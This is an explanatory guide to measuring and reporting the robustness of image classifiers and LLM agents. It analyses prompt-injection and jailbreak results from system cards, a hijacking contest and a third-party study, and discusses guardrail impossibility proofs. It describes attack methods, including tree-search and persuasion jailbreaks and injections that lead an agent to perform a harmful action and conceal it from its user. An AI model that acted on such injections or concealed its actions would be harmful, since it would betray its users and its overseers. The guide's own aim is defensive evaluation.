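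### A model that the gate must reject

The most direct way to test a gate is to give it something that should fail. The 2019 checklist recommends attacking deliberately broken models, because an attack that fails on those is useless.

System A's team needs two such models. One can be the weak model that the team already attacks after every library upgrade, with a robust accuracy of, say, 2%. The other is a copy with the final scores multiplied by 1,000. Multiplying the scores doesn't change which one is largest, so the copy gives the same answer as the original for every possible image, and its true robust accuracy is also 2%. But its extreme confidence can make the gradients vanish. If PGD gives 60% for the copy, the extra 58 points are an error in the test. The gate should reject both models.

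For System B, the team can replace the assistant with a short program that obeys hidden instructions in a random 4% of attempts. The program actually sends the planted secret from the test mailbox, so the exercise also tests the leak-detection script. The gate that makes 200 attempts and fails at the third success should reject this program about 99% of the time. If the gate passes it twice in 20 runs, somebody should find out why. The program doesn't need an LLM, so these runs cost almost nothing.

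The team should repeat these tests whenever the attack code, judge or pass mark changes. The table lists the other checks worth keeping, again with invented limits.

| Possible fault | Distrust System A's pass if | Distrust System B's pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | Square breaks more than 5% of the photographs that survived PGD, or some photographs survive with no limit on epsilon | The attacker model succeeds in fewer than half the scenarios with the safeguards off |
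| Stale or leaked suite | The model resists the attack used in its training far better than any other | Held-out attacks succeed more than twice as often as familiar ones |
| Repeated attacks | All the sticker patterns cover the same part of the sign | The effective number of techniques is below 5 |
| Wrong system | The test and live systems disagree on any of 200 ordinary photographs | A harmless marker in a message doesn't reach the model |
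| Faulty gate | It accepts either of the weakened classifiers | It accepts the 4% stand-in more than once in 20 runs |

The release tool should refuse the weakened models by their hashes, so that a mistake in the gate can't send one to users.

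## Reporting robustness to others

A customer who buys System A may see only a percentage from its tests. "50% robust" could mean that the system still classifies half the photographs correctly under every attack, or that half of all attacks fail, and those can describe very different classifiers. The table shows what the customer needs besides the percentage, again using invented figures, for the new version of System A.

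| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Robust accuracy of 50.0% |
| System version | Weights of 28 September 2026, identified by their hash |
| Safeguards | None; the test covers the classifier alone |
| Threat model | An expert who can read every parameter and change each pixel of the camera image by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps |
| Attack budget | PGD with 20 steps and 5 restarts, and AutoAttack with its standard settings |
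| Unit counted | Photographs; one counts as a failure if either attack succeeds |
| Number of trials | 1,000 photographs |
| 95% interval | 46.9% to 53.1% (Wilson) |
| Judge | A program that compares the model's label with the true one |
| Clean accuracy | 94.0% (92.4% to 95.3%) |
| Stop signs only | 18% under attack, or 9 of 50 (9.8% to 30.8%) |
| Other perturbation sizes | 74% at 4 steps, 27% at 12 |
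| Not covered | Stickers, poisoned training photographs |

The customer should read the result as "at most 50.0%". The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of photographs, so a stronger attack could reduce the figure to well below 46.9%.

Fifty photographs of stop signs are too few for a precise figure, as the wide interval shows. A customer who is worried about vandals can see from the last row that this is the wrong test for them and that they should ask for the sticker results. A table for System B would have much the same rows, with task success and wrongful refusals instead of clean accuracy.

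### Three published results

AI developers publish test results in a system card with each new model. The next table applies the same list to three prompt injection results from 2026: a browser test in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, a Gray Swan test in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and an internal test in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Item | Opus 4.8, browser | Opus 5, Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra, internal |
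|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Attacks succeed in 31.5% of attempts, or 0.5% with safeguards | Attacks succeed in 0.2% of cases after 1 attempt and 2.0% after 15 | The model resists 99.79% of attacks |
| Safeguards | Off and on | Off | Not stated beside the result |
| Threat model | Attacks that professionals found against Opus 4.7 | Contest attacks that work on several models | Attacks by OpenAI's own attacker model, GPT-Red |
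| Attack budget | 10 attempts per scenario | 1, 10 or 15 attempts | Not stated |
| Unit counted | Attempts and scenarios, both given | Scenarios | Queries |
| Number of trials | 129 scenarios | 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Not stated |
| Interval | None | None in the text | None in the text |
| Judge | A program | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clean performance beside it | No | No | No |

The last row matters for Opus 4.8. With safeguards on, attacks on its coding agent succeeded in 2.09% of attempts, compared with 0.43% for the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic still believes that Opus 4.8 strikes a better balance between robustness and false alarms. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it because the injection tables contain no false alarm rate.

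Anthropic tests the coding tool Claude Code with 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, and reports the results for both. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious requests and succeeded on 99.82% of the legitimate ones. Reports can also easily include the number of trials. In an earlier chart of browser attacks, Anthropic stated that each bar was based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which is enough for a reader to work out a rough confidence interval.

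Summaries tend to omit all of this. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor but gives no rate.

### Attempts and scenarios

VentureBeat correctly reported that safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts to attack Opus 4.8's coding agent from 7.03% to 2.09%. The later card for Opus 5 repeats these figures and defines them as the share of all attempts that succeeded, so 7.03% is about 562 successes in 8,000 attempts. Anthropic's table labels the column "1 attempt", which could suggest that the attacker tried once in each of the 40 scenarios, but every rate would then be a multiple of 2.5%, and 7.03% isn't.

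The table gives both units for Opus 4.8 with extended thinking on.

| Setting | Attempts, safeguards off | Attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios, safeguards off | Scenarios, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 (50.0%) | 8 of 14 (57.1%) |
| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5% | 0.5% | 81 of 129 (62.8%) | 5 of 129 (3.9%) |

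In coding, the safeguards stopped 70% of the otherwise successful attempts but protected only 8 of the 23 vulnerable scenarios. They would therefore help more against an attacker who sends one attack to many people than against one who keeps trying the same target. They helped a great deal in the browser by both measures but barely helped in computer use, so a buyer who wants an agent to operate a desktop would learn little from the browser figures.

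Whether attack success is measured per attempt or per scenario can change which model looks better. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.7's coding agent succeeded in 2.34% of attempts, a third of the rate for Opus 4.8. But they succeeded at least once in 24 of the 40 scenarios, one more than for Opus 4.8.

With safeguards, the number of vulnerable computer-use scenarios also rose from 7 to 8, but this is well within chance. Anthropic explains in a footnote that one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. There were only 14 scenarios, and the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in one of them, which gives a Wilson interval of 1.3% to 31%. The rate per attempt, 0.54%, looks more precise because it comes from 2,800 attempts, but all the successes were in that one scenario.

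### How much of a zero belongs to the safeguards

With *auto mode* on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which inspects incoming data and blocks dangerous actions. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with extended thinking and 15 without it.

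Auto mode accounts for most of the robustness. Attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, in 71 of the 129 scenarios without auto mode and in none with it. When the result is zero for both models, readers can learn very little from it about how the models differ.

The test ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that always inspects incoming data, even when auto mode is off. Anthropic left this middle setting out of the test to compare the bare model with the safest configuration. A company whose staff use Cowork without auto mode therefore has no published rate for that setup, though the figure presumably lies somewhere between none and 11 or 15 scenarios.

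The age of the attacks is another reason for caution. The professionals developed them against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.8 card that the attacks might miss weaknesses specific to newer models. Anthropic probably reused them for Opus 5, because the Opus 5 card gives the same unprotected results for Opus 4.8 as the earlier card did. Zero successes in 129 independent scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and an attacker who designed new attacks for Opus 5 and auto mode might exceed that rate.

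Safeguards also complicate comparisons between companies. In the Gray Swan test, Anthropic's models had no additional safeguards, while other companies' models ran on their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards could only have helped the competitors, so they don't explain Opus 5's lead. OpenAI's own Gray Swan result is for a version of Astra with safeguards on, but its jailbreak results are for the model alone. A report that quotes figures from the card needs to state whether safeguards were on for each one.

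### A small rise near 100%

OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection in its internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a rise of 3.56 percentage points and sounds modest. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, and

3.77 / 0.21 ≈ 18

so the attacker succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. In 10,000 attacks, 377 successes would become 21. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, which is the same baseline stated the other way round. Close to 100%, failure rates are easier to understand because they are what changes for the user.

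The factor of 18 is uncertain because it depends on a small number of failures. OpenAI doesn't state the number of queries beside the result. If there were 10,000, the 21 failures would give a Wilson interval of 0.14% to 0.32%, and the improvement could be between about 12-fold and 27-fold, even if the older rate were known exactly.

An average over single queries also doesn't show what a persistent attacker could achieve. For jailbreaks that take several turns, OpenAI plots a worst-case curve. At a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them:

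worst-case success at n = 1 − ASR at n

The most useful feature of the curve is how fast it falls as n grows. OpenAI also reports 95% intervals for its results on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which few developers do.

In the Gray Swan prompt injection test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts per scenario 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. That is roughly a threefold improvement, compared with 18-fold in the internal test. Allowing repeated attempts explains part of the gap, because it narrows the difference between two models. But OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker using its GPT-Red method, and the internal test uses GPT-Red's attacks, so Astra may be better prepared for those than for attacks by outsiders. The Gray Swan result is probably the better guide for a team choosing a model for System B.

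### One model, two rates

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable, even though both are Gray Swan results after 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI used 1,810 from the first quarter and April. The settings or safeguards may also have differed. These differences could explain the gap without either company having made a mistake, and Opus 5's rate on OpenAI's larger set could differ from 2.0% for the same reasons.

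Sol's results allow a rough comparison between the two tests. If Astra's rate on Anthropic's set stood in the same proportion to Sol's as in the other test, it would be 8.5 × 20.0 / 27.0, or about 6.3%, and Opus 5 would still be ahead. However, other results suggest that the proportion may not carry over. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's internal test, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against its sister model Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In Anthropic's Gray Swan results the order is reversed, with 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

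Figures from the same company can be just as hard to compare:

- **A different benchmark.** Opus 4.8's own card gives it a rate of 9.6% on the now retired Agent Red Teaming benchmark, after 100 attempts. Set against Opus 5's 2.0%, this looks like a fivefold improvement. On the newer test with 15 attempts, the rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0%.
- **A stronger attacker.** Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could no longer find successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models. Gray Swan and Anthropic trained a stronger version for the Opus 4.8 coding test, and the card warns readers not to compare the results with earlier ones.
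- **An updated test.** In May, Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of the malicious requests in the Claude Code test and succeeded on 92.12% of the legitimate ones. In July, the Opus 5 card gave 89.42% and 99.82% for the same model, and attributed such differences to updates to the evaluation.

Both companies run older models again on the current test, so comparisons within one table are much safer than comparisons between cards.

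Even in a sound comparison, an average doesn't show how the risk is spread. If Opus 5's 2.0% attack success rate is an equally weighted average of 28 scenarios, their individual rates add up to 56%. Attackers could succeed 56% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27, or 2% of the time in all 28. Results by scenario would let readers see whether work like theirs is at higher risk.

### The contest behind the Gray Swan figures

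The Gray Swan tests grew out of the public agent-hijacking contest that CAISI summarised. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced most of these, but the study documents its method far more fully than a system card does.

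In each scenario, the attacker could write in one place, such as an e-mail, a file or a web page. The attacker could see the conversation so far and knew which action to cause, and the agent had a single turn to respond. A real stranger would rarely know so much, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in one turn. They did not study attacks over several turns, where an attacker could adapt to the agent's replies.

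For an attack to count as a success, the agent usually had to carry out the harmful action and conceal it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and an LLM scored the concealment from 0 to 10, with a score above 7 required. The researchers based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

The concealment rule greatly lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5's replies passed only 23.7% of the time, so its 0.5% rate implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. System B's users would care about the higher figures, because a password sent to a stranger is exposed whether or not the assistant admits it. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 by the contest's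 rule, and about 8 times as vulnerable if only the action counts.

The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, see what the agent did, and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts. The successes make up 12.8% of those and 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts, so an attack that worked but that nobody submitted counts as a failure. Attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results and Opus 4.5 in 13 (35.1%).

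The study gives intervals, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools and 2.41% to 2.62% for coding agents, but they look too narrow. The attempts were far from independent, because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results and people often reused an attack that had worked. Four people each supplied every attack in one of the study's groups of near-identical attacks, and one of those four groups worked in 21 scenarios and against 9 models.

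This evidence is more independent than a developer's own card, but AI developers sponsored the contest and helped design the scenarios. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the authors, as are staff of the British and American government institutes. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, which protects the ranking from their preferences.

### When somebody checks the apparent successes

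*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which doesn't make the models it tests. Its author, Franco, used automated attackers to try to get Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 to help with 7,826 harmful requests. A later revision adds Fable 5.1 and replaces a panel of three LLM judges with one of five. The panel checks every reply that the attack's own scorer marked as a success, and a jailbreak counts only if at least four of the five judges agree.

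All three models faced two kinds of attack. In *tree search*, an attacker model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. In *persuasion*, it rewrites the request once in a more convincing form, such as a question from a researcher, without seeing any reply. The table shows how the results depend on the rule for counting them.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
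|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, at least 1 of 5 judges | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| ASR, at least 4 of 5 judges | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, all 5 judges | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR for tree search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| ASR for persuasion, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Opus 4.8 is the least robust of the three models if one judge is enough to count an attack as successful, and Fable 5.1 is the least robust if four judges must agree. A report that used only one of these rules could support either conclusion, depending on the rule chosen. Fable 5 does best under every rule, but partly because it left 44% of the attempts unanswered. When it did answer, tree search worked on it almost as often as on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is more robust against persuasion whether or not the unanswered attempts are counted.

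The mix of attacks also affects the average. Franco tried 46,956 simple disguises, such as ciphers and encoded text, on Opus 4.8, and only 0.17% of them worked. Pooling these with all the other attacks would give an ASR of 2.0%, about a third of the 5.76% in the table. Averaging across subjects also hides large differences. Against Fable 5.1, 45.6% of the attacks that asked for help with psychological manipulation succeeded, compared with only 1.17% of those on cybersecurity.

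The comparison between the two Fable models is weaker than it looks in the table. Fable 5.1 did worse, but Franco attacked it with a newer attacker model, which may explain some of the difference. Franco argues that this can't be the main cause, partly because the gap for tree search vanishes once unanswered attempts are left out. But the study's own table gives 9.74% and 12.07%, so the gap only shrinks. The much larger gap for persuasion is harder to attribute to the attacker alone.

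All the rates may also be too low, because the panel never reviewed replies that the first scorer had marked harmless. Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts against human ones at scale. The study also doesn't include the filters and monitoring that a company might add to a deployed model, which would make real attacks harder.

A developer's good result and an outsider's bad one can both be correct. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 declined all 300 harmful requests in its election test, while Franco lists election interference among the model's weaker subjects. Anthropic's test sends each request once, without an attacker model to rewrite it after a refusal. The results differ because of the threat model, but a reader who saw only the two percentages would probably suspect that one side had made a mistake.

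Franco kept each judge's verdict on every flagged reply, so the results could be recalculated under every rule without rerunning the attacks. System B's team can do the same and publish how many judges flagged each attempt, with the private details removed. A bank that uses the assistant could then count every attempt that at least one judge flagged, while a less exposed customer could count only those that a majority flagged.

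## Why some attacks will always succeed

Researchers have spent about a decade defending image classifiers, yet the best models on the main public leaderboard still misclassify roughly a quarter of its small test images under attack. Language models are harder to defend because an attacker can write anything. Two recent papers offer proofs that certain defences can't stop every attack. Neither proof establishes that some attacks will always succeed against a system like System B, but the papers' practical advice is good.

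### Image classifiers after a decade of work

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models from the RobustBench leaderboard with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.28% under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness steps per pixel. The best undefended model classifies 99.5% correctly without an attack. The defended models date from 2018 to 2024, so newer ones may do better.

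The averages are much lower, especially on harder sets of pictures.

| Pictures and limit | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8 steps | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8 steps | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

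The last column compares each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. In about half the comparisons across the leaderboard, Bunzel had no published figure for the exact design and used one for a similar design. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points and the loss on CIFAR-10 rises slightly, to 7.92.

Developers have made progress. In late 2020, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* had a clean accuracy (without an attack) of 91.10% and a robust accuracy (under attack) of 65.87%. An undefended model on the same list had 94.78% and 0.00%, respectively.

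Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the failures under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of pictures that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that a permitted change can push into another class, because they lie so close to the border. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a robust error of 24.72%, made up of 6.4% natural error and 18.32% boundary error. TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this distinction, lets developers accept more natural error in return for less boundary error.

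### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy exists in a simple setting. It attributes the trade-off to robust classifiers learning different features from ordinary ones.

Suppose a classifier has to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. The sign's shape gives the right answer 95% of the time, and no change the attacker is permitted to make can alter the shape. The picture also contains 1,000 faint clues in the sign's texture. Each clue averages +0.1 on stop signs and −0.1 on speed-limit signs, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. A single clue is hardly better than a guess, but the average of all 1,000 is right about 99.9% of the time.

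An ordinary classifier would learn to use that average. But an attacker who can shift each clue by 0.2 can turn every +0.1 into −0.1, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the shape is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is nearly 5 points lower than the ordinary classifier's.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), an early study of this trade-off, compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. The best models on the leaderboard have improved on both measures since 2020, which partly counters this finding. However, better methods can raise both figures while a trade-off remains at each stage. Bunzel mentions only two cases in which a defended model beat its undefended counterpart on clean accuracy, by 0.40 and 0.39 points.

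Part of the gap may come from the test itself. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, however much computing power developers use. They also showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too.

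People misclassify some attacked pictures because the attack changes what the picture shows. In one example, people shown an altered picture of a horse no longer agreed that it was a horse, but a classifier that stops calling it a horse still counts as wrong. If about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their labels, roughly 10 of the 25 points missing from the best model's score come from those labels and 15 from the model's own errors.

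The human study was small, and the prediction extends far beyond the data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time, while their best model took a little over 10²¹. A new training method could make the formula obsolete. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across, and a change that hides a horse at that size may not hide a stop sign in a full-size photograph.

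### Vassilev's proof

The best-known impossibility claim for language models comes from Apostol Vassilev, the NIST taxonomy's lead author. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, according to which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and in June NIST presented it as proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

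The argument needs three definitions:

- A *policy*, Π, is an organisation's decision about which prompts are unacceptable.
- Γ is the set of all prompts that the policy forbids. It is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
- A *checker*, C(T, p), is a program that returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the program can verify. Vassilev counts filters, classifiers and other guardrails as checkers.

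The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T for which

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The checker will not accept any proof of T. The statement Vassilev uses is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. A prompt that repeats "please" a million times is long, but a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length has no such shortcut, so any program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole string.

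The proof follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin:

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Write a search program that works through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
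3. This search program is short, because only the number n varies and writing n takes about log₂ n bits. If n is 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
4. Suppose the search program prints a prompt. Then a program of 10,020 bits has printed something that supposedly needs more than 1,000,000 bits, which is a contradiction.

The checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

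### From the theorem to the guardrails

The theorem doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. Before the proof, Vassilev gives a relevant example of a statement to check, that x is a prompt the policy forbids. The proof instead uses a statement about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. No guardrail needs to determine that length. System B's filter, for example, needs to detect whether an e-mail contains a hidden order. A filter could be unable to settle the statement about program length and still detect that a prompt asks for bomb-making instructions.

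As Vassilev writes it, the search program runs through every forbidden prompt up to a given length, so it needs a way to identify which prompts are forbidden. A filter could use the same method to block them.

A system that refuses every prompt is a simple counterexample. Its one rule is finite, and no jailbreak can get past it. The theorem still applies to this system, which can't prove statements about program length any better than any other. So the theorem alone can't imply that some attack will succeed.

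Vassilev also gives a version of the argument for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a finite set of guardrails, though nobody could ever compile it. With 100,000 possible tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and room for a million of them, the number of prompts is a 1 followed by five million zeros. Vassilev rightly says that no organisation could test them all, but that is a limit on testing, and a good filter doesn't need to consider prompts one at a time.

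He could answer that a system that refuses everything is useless and that his claim is about systems people want to use. That is reasonable, but the theorem would then have to assume usefulness, which it doesn't.

The argument could also rest on a different unprovable statement. Suppose System B could run programs and received a message with instructions to run an attachment and, if the program ever finished, forward the user's mail. To judge all such messages correctly, a filter would have to determine which programs finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. So an ideal assistant with unlimited time can't have a filter that stops every harmful message and passes every harmless one. A real team would cap the running time or block all such attachments, and accept losing a few harmless ones.

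The article's more practical argument is that language is ambiguous. One of its examples is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of typed characters. These examples are good reasons to expect any filter to make mistakes, and so is the agent-hijacking contest that CAISI summarised, in which every model failed at least once. The conclusion is probably right for useful, general-purpose systems, but the evidence for it is experience rather than Gödel's theorem.

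### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, do include usefulness among their assumptions. They study a *wrapper*, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. Every prompt has a score for how badly the model behaves in response, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

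- **Continuity.** Similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation.** Safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- **Completeness.** After rewriting, every prompt is safe.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the prompts are points on a line from 0 to 1, each point's position is its score, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave points below the threshold, such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999, where they are. A continuous wrapper can't jump, so it must leave 0.5 where it is too. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper is incomplete.

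This leaves only a prompt exactly at the threshold, which may be harmless if the team has set the threshold cautiously. For a prompt to stay above the threshold after rewriting, the score has to rise faster than the wrapper can reduce it. For Llama-3-8B, an older open model, Bhatt and colleagues estimate that the score rises by about 5 per unit of distance, while an assumed wrapper could reduce it by at most 2 per unit. A prompt 0.05 units past the threshold would then score 0.25 above it before rewriting and at least 0.15 above it afterwards.

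Few real systems meet the theorem's assumptions. It needs a space of prompts without gaps, but text consists of separate characters, and there may be no actual message at the point where the wrapper fails. Many filters also change their output abruptly. System B's filter deletes a message if its score is too high and otherwise leaves it alone, so a tiny change in the message can determine whether it is deleted. Bhatt and colleagues mention input classifiers as an example of the defences they have in mind, but they exclude classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions, along with safety training, output filters and human review.

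The paper's experiment shows that jumping helps. Of 82 types of prompt tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, 66 scored above the threshold. None did after a simulated wrapper that could move each prompt a long way across the grid in one jump was applied. However, this wrapper already had the scores. A real filter has to estimate them, and attackers beat it by making it estimate wrongly. A filter can therefore fall outside the theorem and still work poorly.

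The theorem also has a version for a finite set of prompts, which doesn't need continuity. If a wrapper is complete and leaves safe prompts alone, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Suppose it replaces a hostile e-mail with "message removed". A harmless e-mail that consists of those words has to stay unchanged, so both come out the same.

This does not compromise security, because the filter is supposed to remove the hostile text. But it means nobody can tell from the filter's output whether there was an attack, so System B should log each message before filtering it.

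Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning. The check is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that a particular product meets those assumptions. The researchers report that GPT-5-Mini doesn't meet them. Its worst score was exactly at the threshold of 0.5, so it had no unsafe prompts for the theorem to apply to.

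### Defences that keep changing

Vassilev considers a fixed set of guardrails, while a team with a CI pipeline keeps changing them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when repeated testing and repair would be enough. For a finite number of possible attacks, N, they assume that the team has a probability of at least q of finding each attack that still works in every round of testing, that every repair works by the next round, and that later changes never undo an earlier repair.

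Each attack then has at most a (1 − q)ᵗ chance of surviving t rounds. Adding these chances gives

P(any attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − q)ᵗ

The expected number of attacks that still work falls towards zero, so the team will eventually fix them all, but it may take a long time. With 10,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per night, the team needs about 1,200 nights to be 95% sure of having finished. With a 10% chance, it needs about 120 nights.

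Attacks can be eliminated much faster when each repair stops a whole family of them. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in 20 equal families, and each night's test tries one attack at random. Fixing all 1,000 would take 7,485 nights on average if each repair stopped only the attack tried, but 72 if it stopped that attack's whole family.

All three assumptions are doubtful in practice. An attacker model that reuses one trick may have no chance of finding some attacks. Repairs can fail, although Majumdar and Chavan show that the result still holds if each repair has a reasonable chance of working. Further training can also weaken earlier protection, and a regression suite detects this only for the attacks it contains.

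The number of possible attacks may also keep growing, for example when the assistant gets a new tool or can read longer messages. Suppose there is an endless numbered list of attacks and the team fixes one each night, in order. Attack 500 stops working on night 500, and every other attack is eventually fixed too. But on any given night infinitely many attacks still work, so every version of the defence is incomplete. Majumdar and Chavan reconcile their result with Vassilev's in this way.

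A filter that blocked everything would also satisfy this model. Majumdar and Chavan's practical test therefore requires a new filter to block every stored attack and pass every stored harmless message. System B's team can add the same rule to its first tier.

The rest of the paper models the economics of attack and defense as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. The defender first chooses m, the rate at which it finds and fixes a weakness before anyone uses it, and μ (mu), the rate at which it repairs the damage after a successful attack. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Let v be what the attacker earns per day while an exploit works, r the rate of discovery per unit of effort, and c the cost of a unit of effort.

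A small effort a gives the attacker roughly an ra/m chance of finding the weakness before the defender. The exploit then lasts 1/μ days on average and earns v/μ. The expected gain is vra/(mμ) and the cost is ca, so searching doesn't pay if

m × μ ≥ vr/c

More effort brings the attacker diminishing returns, so if a small effort isn't worthwhile, a large one won't be either. In the paper's main example, v is 4 and r and c are both 1, so the product of m and μ has to reach 4 to deter the attacker. If m and μ are both 1, the attacker searches and succeeds half the time. Either doubling both rates or making repairs four times as fast would remove the incentive to search.

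A defender may sensibly stop short of that. In another of the paper's examples, the cheapest plan overall includes spending on both discovery and repair, and the attacker still succeeds a third of the time. Majumdar and Chavan chose these figures as illustrations and did not fit them to real attacks. Deterrence would probably be difficult for System B, because an e-mail costs almost nothing to send and a trick that works on one user may work on thousands.

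### Limiting the damage

Alongside Vassilev's article, NIST recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. Vassilev aims to make new exploits too expensive for attackers to find. This aim resembles the condition in the Stackelberg game and doesn't depend on his proof.

System B's nightly run and regression suite already cover the searching and much of the updating. Limits on damage can work even against attacks that nobody has foreseen. For example, the team could let the assistant read only the last 30 days of mail, cap it at five sent messages an hour and block it from changing security settings. The team could also give users a switch that cuts off the assistant's access. A stranger who finds a new injection would then have less access, and for a shorter time.

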